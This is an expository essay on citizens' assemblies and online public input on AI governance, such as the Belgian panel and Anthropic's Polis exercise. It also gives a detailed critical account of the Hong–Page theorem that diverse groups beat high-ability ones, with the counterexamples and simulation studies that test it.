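# Public deliberations on AI and the conditions under which diversity beats ability

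## Public deliberation on AI and the claim for diverse groups

A public deliberation on AI is an organised exercise in which ordinary people, rather than specialists or officials, work out what they think should happen with artificial intelligence. Governments, universities and AI companies have run these exercises in the past few years, in very different formats.

Between February and April 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot met for three weekends at the Egmont Palace in Brussels. The Belgian government convened them during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. They watched demonstrations of AI in 15 fields, questioned people from universities, business and government, talked in small groups, and voted on each message in a joint text. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU*, the report that the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union published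 in 2024, the members wrote that their vision "accurately reflects the attitudes of all citizens toward AI".

The year before, about 1,000 Americans had accepted an online invitation from the AI company Anthropic to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Each voted on short statements, 34 on average, and could add new ones. They never met, and they could not reply to one another or question an expert. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles for training an experimental model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the project perhaps one of the first cases in which "members of the public have collectively directed the behavior of a language model".

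Both exercises were reported as the public's view on AI. Someone who has to decide what to do about AI may also want to know whether the conclusions are right. A 2004 theorem about diverse groups gives one reason to hope so, but it holds only under conditions that a real exercise may not meet.

### The formats

Sortition is selection by lottery, usually with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. The practice goes back to ancient Athens. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls the modern two-stage version a civic lottery. The organiser first invites a very large number of randomly chosen people. A second draw, among those who volunteer, then produces a group that roughly matches the population on the chosen traits. Quotas can correct for age or schooling, but they do little about the fact that everyone in the final group was willing to give up the time.

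A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by sortition to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and citizens' panels are all mini-publics. Their members are supposed to weigh evidence and look for common ground. The OECD distinguishes this from debate, where each side tries to win, and from bargaining, where people trade concessions. Members aim for proposals that a large proportion of them can at least accept, and they vote only at intermediate stages or when they can't agree. They produce a single set of recommendations in the name of the whole group.

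A deliberative poll records each member's opinion separately and does not require the members to agree. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988, and Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out the steps. Pollsters survey a random sample. Its members then receive balanced briefing material, meet for a weekend, discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and put their own questions to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again, and the result is the change between the two sets of answers. Fishkin's centre takes that change to represent what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become better informed. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used the method for its Community Forums on AI.

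Polis, the tool that Anthropic used, is open-source software in which people submit short statements and vote on other people's. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) explains it with an example conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants see one statement at a time, such as "Cats require less care", and click agree, disagree or pass. Someone who finds the framing too narrow can submit "rabbits are undervalued", which others can then vote on. The convener, who runs the conversation, supplies the opening statements and decides how strictly to screen new ones.

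The software then sorts people who vote alike into two to five groups. It also scores each statement for agreement across the groups by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares together. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the tool's developers, describes this calculation. With two groups, a statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scores only 0.18, even if the first group is so large that this statement has more supporters overall.

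Whether voting on Polis counts as deliberation depends on the definition. Small and colleagues present it as a way to scale deliberation up. The OECD distinguishes deliberation from "opinion giving", in which people state their views without first learning about the issue or having to listen to anyone, and which it associates with online platforms and town hall meetings. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is closer to the OECD's view and describes Polis as "a minimally reflective process". The label matters less than what participants can do. A member of the Belgian panel could propose a change to somebody else's sentence, whereas a Polis voter can only accept it, reject it, pass, or submit a rival one.

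### The claim about diverse groups

Lu Hong and Scott Page published their theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They claim that a team picked at random from a diverse population of capable problem solvers can do better than a team of the individually best ones. This is more surprising than the familiar idea that a group can beat its best member, because it implies that picking the best people can be the wrong way to build a team.

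Page explains in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* that the best solvers may well think alike. If they all became good at a task by settling on similar methods, then as a team they try similar things and get stuck at the same point. Researchers often picture the problem as a landscape, where each place is a possible answer and its height is how good that answer is. Climbers who share a method end up on the same middling hill. A mixed team sets off in several directions, many of which lead nowhere. But *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that its members are less likely to get stuck at the same time or in the same place, so one member is more likely to be able to carry on from where another stopped.

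Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, has argued for democracy partly on the grounds that variety of thinking can matter more to a group than the ability of its individual members, so the many may govern better than the few. In *What Does It Mean to Take Diversity Seriously?* (2018), she retells one of her examples, in which muggers keep attacking people on a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut. The police think of catching the muggers or parking a patrol car in plain sight. A more varied group suggests putting solar lamps on the bridge, which fit the budget and may deter muggers better.

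The story shows how the mechanism could work but is not evidence that it does. The varied group in it also differs from a random sample of the public. It includes police, railroad engineers, city officials and accountants as well as concerned citizens, so much of its diversity is in expertise. Landemore extends the argument to groups chosen by lot by adding the premises that nobody knows in advance which differences will matter and that citizens are on average competent enough to address most political questions. She qualifies the general claim with the words "under certain conditions". Critics, including the mathematician Abigail Thompson and the philosopher Jason Brennan, have disputed the theorem or its use in politics, and Page and Landemore have both replied.

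### Legitimacy, preferences and correctness

People value public deliberations for at least three things, and they often run them together.

One is legitimacy, which means that the people who have to live with a decision have good reason to accept how it was made. This was part of Anthropic's motive. Its employees had written the principles that its model Claude followed, and Anthropic acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing the model's values. A decision can be legitimate without being right, just as a fairly elected government is legitimate even if the voters chose badly.

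Another is information about what people want. Here the exercise works like a survey, and it succeeds if the sample mirrors the population and the method does not distort what the members think. Fishkin makes this kind of claim in Stanford University's *Navigating the Future of AI* when he says that one of Meta's forums revealed "the public's considered judgments". The Belgian panel members also made it when they wrote about the attitudes of all citizens. A more ambitious claim for deliberative polls is that they show what a better-informed public would conclude, but this is still a claim about the public, not about whether its conclusions would be correct.

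A deliberation may also provide evidence about what is correct, meaning whether a factual claim is true or whether a policy would do what its supporters expect. Suppose a panel recommends labeling AI-generated images so that fewer people fall for fakes. The panel's support may make the labels legitimate and may show that the public wants them, but people could still fall for fakes just as often.

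Advocates of random selection do not always appeal to correctness. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) mention close to 600 deliberations of this type that the OECD had documented over 20 years. They say such bodies are appealing because their proposals come closer to what the wider population wants and because people accept them more readily, which are claims about preferences and legitimacy. Writing about Anthropic's exercise in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026, Landemore went further and claimed that public input "doesn't just confer legitimacy, it can make a model better". The claim that it can improve a model needs its own evidence. She cites tests of the model that Anthropic trained, which are at least the right kind of evidence, since facts about who took part could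 not show that the model had improved.

It is hard to keep factual questions out of public deliberation by asking only about values, because most recommendations involve both. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* draws a sensible line roughly between the two, describing assemblies as well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. The organisers of a four-day assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, whose report the EPFL AI Center (2025) published, wanted to gather the members' perceptions, concerns and expectations and then have them formulate concrete proposals for political authorities. Perceptions and expectations are facts about the members, but a proposal normally also includes a forecast that doing one thing will bring about another, and that forecast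 can be wrong however widely people share the value behind the proposal.

The same mixture appears in a much larger proposal from September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Landemore and Tang (2026) want a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of the AI companies and national governments, to help slow the development of the most powerful systems. Much of their argument is about trust: a company or a country will hold back only if it can believe that its rivals are holding back too, so all sides need a witness they find credible. An assembly might serve as that witness without knowing much about AI, but choosing the right pace requires judging how soon dangerous abilities will arrive and what a delay would achieve.

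From here on, the question is whether a group's conclusion is correct. The conclusion's epistemic weight is how much it should change a person's belief that it is correct. That depends on how much more likely the group was to reach the conclusion if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks the image labels have a 50% chance of working, then learns that a panel endorsed them. If panels like this one endorse labels nine times in ten whether or not the labels work, she should stay at 50%. If they would endorse a working scheme nine times in ten but a useless one only three times in ten, she should move to 75%. She cannot tell which kind of panel it is from a representative sample and a unanimous vote alone.

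### The conditions

The Hong–Page theorem could give her a reason to move if the panel is enough like the groups in the theorem. Whether it is depends on an assumption about the members' goals, here called the shared standard, and on four conditions.

- The shared standard is that all members rank the possible answers from worse to better in the same way.
- The capability condition is that each member, given any proposed answer, leaves it alone or improves it, and never makes it worse.
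- The diversity condition is that for every answer short of the best, at least one member can find a better one.
- The pool-size condition is that the group is large enough, and comes from a large and varied enough pool, to contain the approaches that the problem needs.
- The aggregation condition is that members build on each other's answers until nobody can improve the result, which in the theorem takes the place of voting.

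Each of these conditions could fail at the bridge in New Haven. If some members cared mainly about muggings and others mainly about how the bridge looked, they might not agree that lamps were an improvement, and the group would have no shared standard. If a confident member could persuade the group to drop the lamps and return to the patrol car, the capability condition would fail. If nobody present could think of lighting, the group would stop at the patrol car because it lacked diversity, and a team of four from a pool of forty police officers might well have this problem. And if everyone voted on the ideas they had arrived with, the lamps could lose, because the one person who had thought of them would have only one vote.

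A group that doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions may still reach the right answer, but expecting it to would require a reason other than the theorem, such as a record of similar groups getting similar questions right.

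## What the Hong–Page theorem assumes and proves

The groups in the theorem consist of mathematical functions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page start with a finite set X of possible answers to a problem, such as all the ways to design a gasoline engine. A function V gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and the best answer, t, has a value of 1.

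A problem solver is a function φ from X to X. If a solver starts from answer x, then φ(x) is the answer where its search ends. When φ(x) = x, the solver is stuck at x. A solver's ability is the value of its final answer, averaged over all possible starting answers.

Solvers are diverse in this model if they get stuck in different places. They may differ in how they represent the problem, or in their heuristics, the methods they use to move from one candidate answer to another. Hong and Page call this functional diversity and distinguish it from identity diversity, which includes differences in ethnicity, culture and training. They find it plausible that age, gender or race influences how people approach a problem. They also warn that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust, neither of which the model includes.

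### The assumptions

The proof needs more than the four conditions that informal accounts usually give. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, documents that Page listed four in 2007 and Landemore followed him. The full list below includes the absence of ties, an assumption missing from the 2004 paper.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
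| Shared standard | V is the same function for every φ | All solvers rank the answers in the same way. |
| One best answer | V(t) = 1, and V(x) < 1 for every other x | No other answer is as good as t. |
| No ties | If V(x) = V(y), then x = y | No two answers have the same value. |
| Capability | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every φ and every x | No solver ever makes an answer worse. |
| Idempotence | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) | A second try by the same solver changes nothing. |
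| Difficulty | For every φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ t | Every solver sometimes misses the best answer. |
| Diversity | For every x ≠ t there is a φ with φ(x) ≠ x | Wherever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, some solver can move on. |
| One best solver | A single φ has the highest average V(φ(x)) | No two solvers tie for first place in ability. |
| Relay work | The group stops at x only if φ(x) = x for every member | The group goes on until everyone is stuck. |
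| Repeated draws | Every draw picks φ with the same probability μ(φ) > 0 | The same solver can come up again and again. |

The capability assumption is much stronger than it may sound. A solver that improves 99 answers out of 100 and slightly worsens the other violates it, so Landemore's paraphrase, that the solvers are "relatively smart (or not too dumb)", understates it. Page's 2007 version requires only that someone could list the answers where each solver gets stuck. Romaniega points out that a solver that turned every proposal into the worst possible answer would meet this requirement, since its list would have one entry.

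If solvers are idempotent and work in relay, adding a copy of one doesn't help, because the copy gets stuck wherever the original does. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that this describes algorithms better than people. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people probably wouldn't.

Hong and Page leave the procedure open, as long as the group doesn't stop early. Members can work as a relay, taking turns to improve one answer, or as a tournament, all trying at once and then continuing from the best attempt.

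### A worked example

Romaniega gives an example with four answers and three solvers that meets all these assumptions. Each solver's column shows the answer that solver reaches from each starting answer. All four starting answers are equally likely.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
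| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average alone | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 ends at b, b, d and d, so its average is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4, the best of the three.

When solvers 2 and 3 work in relay from a, solver 2 is stuck, but solver 3 moves to b. Solver 2 then moves to c, where both are stuck. They also end at c if they start from b or c, and they reach d only if they start there. Their joint average is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 13/16, so together they beat solver 1, although each does worse than solver 1 individually. If solver 1 joins them, it can take the group from c to d, so the three always reach the best answer and average 1.

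Solvers 2 and 3 have the same individual score, but solver 2 is a much better partner for solver 1. Solver 3 can only move from a to b, which solver 1 can already do, so that pair still averages 3/4. Solver 2 can move on from b, where solver 1 gets stuck, so together they always reach d. Hong and Page draw the general lesson that what a person adds to a group depends on who else is in it, and that test scores may be a poor guide to this. It is probably the most useful idea in their paper, and it doesn't depend on random selection or large numbers.

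### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two groups of n solvers each. The random group consists of all the solvers from n random draws. The group of the best consists of the n solvers with the highest individual ability from a separate set of N draws, where N is larger than n. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are values of n and N for which the random group performs better on average.

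One half of the proof shows that a large random group almost certainly contains the solvers it needs. Take any answer x short of the best. At least one solver can move on from x, and each draw picks that solver with probability at least m, where m is the probability of drawing the rarest solver. The chance that n draws all miss it is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. If |X| is the number of answers, there are |X| − 1 answers short of the best. As Hong and Page show, the chance that the group can get stuck at any of them is therefore at most

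(|X| − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ.

This shrinks towards zero as n grows, and it does so quickly enough that, with probability one, the random group finds the best answer from every starting point once n is large enough.

The other half deals with the group of the best. A single solver has the highest ability, and since every solver sometimes fails, its average is below 1. Hong and Page choose n large enough for the random group to beat that average. Each draw picks the best solver with probability p, so it comes up about pN times in N draws. They make N at least 2n/p, and also large enough for the best solver to come up more than half as often as expected. The draws then include at least n copies of it, so the top n are all copies. Since n copies do no better than one, the random group outperforms the group of the best.

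In Romaniega's example, suppose each draw is equally likely to pick any of the three solvers, so that m and p are both 1/3. For a random group of ten, the bound on the chance of getting stuck is 3 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 5%. The exact chance is about 3.5%, because the group can get stuck only if it lacks solver 1 or solver 2. The formula 2n/p gives N = 60. Solver 1 should come up about 20 times in 60 draws, so the ten best are almost certainly all copies of solver 1, and they average 3/4. The random ten will most likely average 1.

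### What a single mistake does

Suppose that solver 3 wrongly moves from c to b. Its average when working alone falls only slightly, from 11/16 to 10/16. The error does much more damage in relay with solver 2, which moves the group from b to c. Solver 3 then moves it back to b, and they repeat this cycle without ever settling. The same happens from every starting answer except d.

Adding solver 1 may not help. It could move the group from c to d only if its turn comes while the group is at c. If the solvers start from a and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, solver 3 always undoes solver 2's improvement before solver 1 gets another turn. If solver 1 comes straight after solver 2, the group reaches d. Before the mistake, the order didn't matter. Every change was an improvement, so the three solvers had to stop after at most three changes, and d was the only place where they could all stop.

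Romaniega builds a rival theorem on this kind of failure and calls it "Ability Trumps Diversity". He adds a rule for disagreements. If one member changes the answer and the next changes it back, the group stops and returns the answer it had before the two moves. He then compares an "ability" group with a "diversity" group. Members of the ability group never make an answer worse, but for most answers short of the best, only one of them can improve it. The diversity group can make a much wider range of improvements, but one member changes one answer to a worse one. The ability group reaches the best answer with probability one. The diversity group has some chance of ending in a disagreement, so it does worse on average.

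The theorem's name overstates its result. The ability group still meets the diversity condition, because someone in it can always improve an answer that isn't the best, and the other group may lose by only a tiny margin. Romaniega doesn't claim that his theorem has any social content. But the theorem does show that the capability condition matters, since a single bad move is enough to remove the guarantee of success.

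### Tied answers

Thompson showed that the theorem as Hong and Page printed it is false, using another example with four answers and three solvers. Answer a is worth 1, b and c are worth 2, and d is worth 3 (the scale makes no difference). Solver 1 moves from a to d but gets stuck at b and c. Solver 2 moves from a or b to c. Solver 3 moves from a or c to b. Averaged over the four starting answers, the values they reach are 5/2, 9/4 and 9/4.

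Some solver can always move, so the example satisfies the diversity assumption in its symbolic form, φ(x) ≠ x. But b and c have equal value, so moving between them doesn't improve the answer, and no solver can get from either of them to d. The three solvers together do no better than solver 1 alone, so no random group can beat solver 1. Thompson fixes this by requiring V to be one-to-one, which is the no-ties assumption in the table, so that any change that doesn't make an answer worse must make it better.

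Page replied in a 2015 letter that the example broke a condition in his book, that some solvers can always find an answer of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book words the condition differently. For every answer except the best, there must be some solvers for whom it is not a "local optimum." Each side can cite the 2004 paper, which defines a local optimum in two ways that can differ only when there are ties. Hong and Page first define it as an answer from which a solver sees nothing of higher value. No solver in Thompson's example can improve on b or c, so the example breaks the condition under that definition. For the theorem, however, they define a solver's local optima as the answers where it stops. Solver 2 doesn't stop at b and solver 3 doesn't stop at c, so the example meets the condition under this second definition.

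Daniel Kuehn played down the problem in a 2017 article that Romaniega quotes. He wrote that shoppers who are indifferent between another apple and another orange still make it to the cashier, so a simple tie-breaking rule would deal with the "mathematical hiccup". Romaniega answers that such a rule can choose between b and c but cannot produce d. He is right that the rule wouldn't help this group, but Kuehn's suggestion does repair the theorem if everyone uses the same rule to rank the tied answers. If they all rank c slightly above b, solver 3 makes an answer worse by moving from c to b, so the group fails the capability condition and is no longer a counterexample.

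So the error is real but easy to fix, and the corrected theorem is true. It is harder to say whether the theorem addresses the comparison people cite it for.

### Copies of the best solver

Hong and Page introduce their result with a hiring problem. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%. It can hire the 20 with the highest scores (leaving aside the single top scorer) or 20 at random. Hong and Page say they provide conditions under which the random 20 are better.

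Thompson uses a die to show how different the groups in the proof look. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. Group A consists of the solvers that come up in 50 throws, and the chance that any of the six is missing is less than one in a thousand. Group B consists of the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws, which will almost certainly be 50 copies of solver 1. Group A always succeeds and group B sometimes fails, as the theorem requires. But an employer choosing among six people could not form either group, because both contain copies of the same solver.

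Thompson argues that the proof needs n and N to be larger than the number of distinct solvers. In Romaniega's shorter proof, the random group needs to include only the best solver and one other that can improve on it somewhere. That doesn't make the required numbers much more realistic. With 12 equally likely solvers, it takes 18 draws on average to collect a particular pair and about 37 to collect all 12.

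If each solver exists only once, the theorem's conclusion may or may not hold. In Romaniega's example, solver 1 ranks first and solvers 2 and 3 tie for second, so the top two depend on how the tie is broken. If solver 2 is chosen, the top two always reach d and no random pair can beat them. If solver 3 is chosen, the top two average only 3/4 as a pair, and any other pair does better.

The assumption that there is one best solver is also more restrictive than Hong and Page suggest. They state that it holds automatically if no answers are tied and every starting answer is equally likely, but Romaniega gives a recipe for counterexamples. Suppose four answers are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver gets stuck at 0.2 and 0.3 but can move from 0.5 to 1. Another moves from 0.2 or 0.3 to 0.5 and gets stuck there. The two tie with an average of 0.625, and together they always reach the best answer,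 so no random group can beat a top group that contains both of them.

If the value of the third answer rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the solver that stops there averages 0.6325 and becomes the only best one. Under the theorem's rules, the top group then consists entirely of copies of that solver and loses to a large enough random group. Hong and Page are right that exact ties are rare. But here a difference in ability of less than 0.01 determines whether the best performers form a perfect team or a losing one, and nobody can measure a real person's ability that precisely.

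Hong and Page acknowledge that identical top performers are an artifact of the finite version. They write that in a more general version, the best solvers are similar but not identical. Romaniega replies that the general proof relies on a further assumption that the top performers cluster around the best one. So in both versions, the best performers are alike because of how Hong and Page set up the pool and the draws. The theorem therefore isn't evidence for Page's explanation that top performers tend to think alike, though that may well be true of some professions.

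### Whether the conclusion is already in the assumptions

Thompson calls the corrected theorem trivial, and Romaniega makes the charge precise by removing the probability. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes fails, that no solver ever makes an answer worse, and that some solver can always improve an answer that isn't yet optimal. The last two assumptions mean that all the solvers together always succeed, so they beat the best solver. The random draws only ensure that one group contains every solver it needs and the other contains only copies of the best solver. Romaniega says that when Page calls the theorem "a mathematical truth", he might as well be asserting that if p and q, then p and q.

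The critics' complaint has to be that the Hong–Page proof adds very little to its assumptions, since any valid proof only brings out what its assumptions contain. Romaniega compares the theorem with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of many independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right slightly more than half the time. That conclusion is hard to see from the assumptions alone. The critics seem to be right that most of the Hong–Page theorem's content is in its assumptions, and anyone who wants to use the theorem has to argue for them.

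The assumptions are also stronger than the conclusion requires. Romaniega derives a corollary, essentially one half of the original proof, that a large enough random group beats the best solver, always finds the best answer and unanimously accepts it. Real groups don't do this. Landemore herself has written that deliberation "rarely produces unanimity", and Romaniega concludes that Landemore must give up at least one of the assumptions.

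She could answer that the model is an idealisation, and that a group which roughly meets the assumptions should get roughly the theorem's result. That is a reasonable hope, but it would need its own argument, because a single bad move in the example above sent solvers 2 and 3 round in circles.

Unanimity in the model also does not show that a group has found the best answer. Under the assumptions, a group of any size ends in agreement, because it stops only when no member can offer anything better. Before solver 3 was altered, solvers 2 and 3 agreed on c from three of the four starting points, even though c was not the best answer.

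Some replies to Thompson do not dispute the mathematics. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019), which Romaniega lists among the rejoinders, argues that diversity explains why random groups do well in Hong and Page's computer simulations, whereas Thompson credits randomness. Even if Singer is right, the theorem still needs all of its assumptions. Barrett's more recent defence, *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), argues that critics have been wrong to dismiss the result as irrelevant to real democracies.

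The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads the result more modestly. A track coach choosing a relay team picks the fastest runners, and many people generalise from cases like this that the best team always consists of the best individuals. On his reading, Hong and Page showed that this isn't a conceptual truth, because it fails in at least one model of group work. None of the objections above applies to that claim. But the claim is only about what can happen, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular group drawn by lot will do well.

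### Questions with only two options

Weymark (2014) proved in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that no group can satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions when there are only two options. He notes that deliberative assemblies often narrow their choices to two.

The theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. Suppose the options are to require labels on AI-generated images or not, and requiring them is better. The diversity assumption implies that at least one solver can move away from the worse option, and the only place to go is the better one. The capability assumption implies that the same solver stays at the better option if they start there. That solver would find the better option from either starting point without a group's help, but the theorem also assumes that every solver sometimes fails.

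With three options the contradiction disappears. One solver might see how to get from the worst option to the middle one, and another how to get from the middle one to the best, even if neither could get from worst to best alone. For questions with only two answers, any case for diversity has to rest on a different model, such as the one Duijf (2026) proposes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*.

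The number of options can also change during a single meeting. While panel members are drafting a recommendation on labels, they can change what it covers, who has to comply and what exceptions it allows, so they have many possible answers to improve on. They have only two options once the chair puts the finished text to a yes-or-no vote.

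## Simulations and experiments on diverse and expert groups

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which some of their theorem's assumptions fail, and randomly chosen groups still beat groups of the best problem solvers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, treat this simulation as the main evidence for the claim that diversity beats ability, and the theorem as an explanation of the logic behind it. They rebuilt the simulation, got the same result, and then changed the settings to see when that result holds.

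### The ring of 2,000 answers

The problem is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible answer, and its value is a random whole number from 1 to 100. The problem solvers, called agents, move around the ring looking for higher values. Each agent's heuristic is three different numbers from 1 to 12 in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

Suppose an agent with the numbers 5, 1 and 11 starts at point 112, which has a value of 80. It first checks the point five steps to the right and moves there if the value is above 80. From its current point, it then checks one step ahead, then 11, then five again, moving whenever the value is higher. It stops when none of its three numbers leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

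The nine agents in a group take turns in a fixed order, each starting where the last one stopped, until all nine are stuck at the same point. Grim and colleagues compared the nine agents that scored highest individually with nine chosen at random, on 1,000 different rings. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the best nine averaged 92.53, a small margin, but the random group won 97.6% of the runs.

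The diversity condition fails in this simulation. No agent can look more than 12 steps ahead, so a point worth 95 stops every agent if none of the next 12 points is worth more. The random groups still win, which supports the reply that a group need not meet every assumption of the theorem exactly. But the capability condition and the shared standard still hold fully, because every agent sees the true value of each point it checks and no agent moves to a lower one.

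In the simulations, each agent also exists only once, whereas the top group in the proof consists of identical copies. The top agents are still very alike. On one ring that Grim and colleagues list, all nine top agents had the numbers 4 and 12, and the group had only five of the 12 numbers between them. Nine random agents have about 11 between them on average.

Some of this similarity comes from how Hong and Page built the pool, which contains all six orderings of every set of three numbers. Four of the nine top agents on that ring had the numbers 4, 5 and 12 in different orders. Agents with the same three numbers get stuck at exactly the same points, so these four are not diverse in the theorem's sense.

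### Problems where skill carries over

Many readers have used the result as an argument against experts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for example, took it to show that diverse nonexperts do better than experts at solving many problems. Hong and Page mostly avoid the word "expert", and Grim and colleagues think they are right to. An expert at judging the fuel efficiency of cars should also do well on next year's models. But when the rings are random, an agent's success on one barely predicts its success on another, so Grim and colleagues suggest calling the top agents the "luckiest".

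They made the rings smoother to get problems where skill carries over. The computer gives random values to only some of the points and joins those points with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is the average distance between these points. On a smooth ring, the points next to a good answer are usually fairly good too, so an agent can climb towards a peak step by step.

The same numbers then work well across different rings. At a smoothing factor of 4, nearly all the top agents have both 1 and 12. The 1 lets an agent climb a slope without overshooting the top, and the 12 gives it the best chance of jumping across a valley.

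*Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, a longer version of the same paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, measures how well the agents' scores on one ring predict their scores on another equally smooth ring. The table shows these correlations alongside the winner of the relay contest, with groups of nine and numbers up to 12.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation between scores on two rings | Better group in relay |
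|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | Random nine |
| 1 | 0.89 | Random nine |
| 2 | 0.96 | Random nine |
| 3 | 0.98 | Random nine |
| 4 | 0.98 | About equal |
| 6 | 0.98 | Best nine |

The best nine score higher than the random nine on rings with a smoothing factor above about 4, but always by a small margin. At a factor of 6, the best nine average 0.760 and the random nine 0.756, out of a maximum of 1.

Grim and colleagues conclude that diversity beats ability only where it is doubtful that the ability is real expertise. Their correlations support this only roughly, as they acknowledge in the longer version. At smoothing factors of 1 to 3, skill carries over almost perfectly, yet the random groups still win. So on some problems in this model, a team of real experts loses to a random group.

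Random groups also recover their lead if the agents have more numbers to draw on. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best nine win when the numbers go up to 12, but the random nine win when they go up to 24. Under Grim and colleagues' "rule of three", random groups do better when the largest available number is at least about three times the smoothing factor. This also fits the crossover at a smoothing factor of 4 when the numbers go up to 12. They interpret the numbers as the ideas and methods available for tackling a problem. The best performers probably know the ones that matter if there are only a few, but a group of similar people will miss more of them if there are many.

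### Group size, mixed groups and coverage

Hong and Page reported that it didn't seem to matter whether a group worked in relay or as a tournament, but Grim and colleagues found that it matters a lot. In a tournament, where all members search at once and continue from the best result, random groups have a strong advantage as long as the numbers go above 10. They win on many of the smoother rings where they lost in relay.

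Mixed groups do better still. In tournaments with numbers up to 12, Grim and colleagues found that any group of nine with at least one top agent and one random agent beat both the all-top and all-random groups, at every smoothness they tried. Groups with three or four top agents did best. In relay on the smoother rings, the best groups had seven or eight top agents and one or two random ones.

This may be the most useful result for anyone designing a panel, since a panel can include some experts without being made up entirely of them. However, the top agents in these mixed groups work on the answer as full members, unlike an expert who gives a talk, takes questions and leaves.

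Grim and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine agents and found that random groups did better relative to groups of top agents as group size increased. Three random agents have about seven of the 12 numbers between them on average, while nine have about 11. A group of top agents gains less from growing because the new members mostly bring numbers the group already has.

Coverage, meaning how many of the available numbers a group's members have between them, also explains why random groups do well. Thompson had attributed their success to randomness, since random algorithms beat deterministic ones in many applications. Grim and colleagues tested this by building groups whose members repeated each other's numbers as little as possible. These groups beat the random ones at every level of smoothness, which would not be expected if randomness were the advantage.

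Singer's reply to Thompson includes a similar result, that diverse groups clearly beat random ones under some measures of diversity. Thompson had found that the most diverse groups generally did not beat random ones, but she used Hong and Page's measure, which doesn't closely track coverage.

A lottery is only a convenient way to cover different approaches, and deliberately recruiting people who have them would work better. Landemore's premise that nobody knows in advance which differences will matter is reasonable for politics, but it doesn't apply to the simulation, where anyone can read an agent's numbers.

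### Whether the simulation gives ability a chance

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, think diversity probably helps groups, but they argue that Hong and Page's models can't show that it beats ability. They found that nearly half of all random groups of ten have all 12 step sizes, and most of the others lack only one. A group with all 12 can try every point within reach. On a random ring, the value of one point gives no information about the next, so there is no cleverer way to search and ability can't help.

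In an earlier paper, *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021) called this an "impoverished implementation" of problem solving and proposed a different ring. They laid a stairway of rising values over the random points. If the stairs are 5 and 12 points apart, for example, an agent needs both numbers to climb them.

On these rings, the top agents generally beat random groups. They do best when the group is small and the stairway requires few different numbers. Random groups have a slight advantage when the group is large and the stairway requires many different numbers.

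Reijula and Kuorikoski designed the stairway to reward particular combinations of numbers, so it is not very surprising that agents with those combinations do well. But the random ring is just as one-sided in the other direction. Neither ring shows which kind of problem is more common in the real world, and people's views on that will largely decide which simulation they find convincing.

Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older Hong–Page model, which Page has often used to explain the idea. In this model, an answer is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and each heuristic reverses a particular set of them. Random groups and top groups did about equally well. This is weak evidence against diversity, because the model severely limits the answers any group can reach. Applying heuristic A, then B, then A again gives the same string as applying B alone. A solver with four heuristics can therefore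 reach at most 2⁴ = 16 strings, however large the problem is, and adding a member with a different heuristic lets the group reach few new ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that this way of modelling heuristics needs replacing.

### Members who value different things

All of these simulations still assume a shared standard. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that this may be unrealistic even for science, where researchers can disagree about how good the same approach is.

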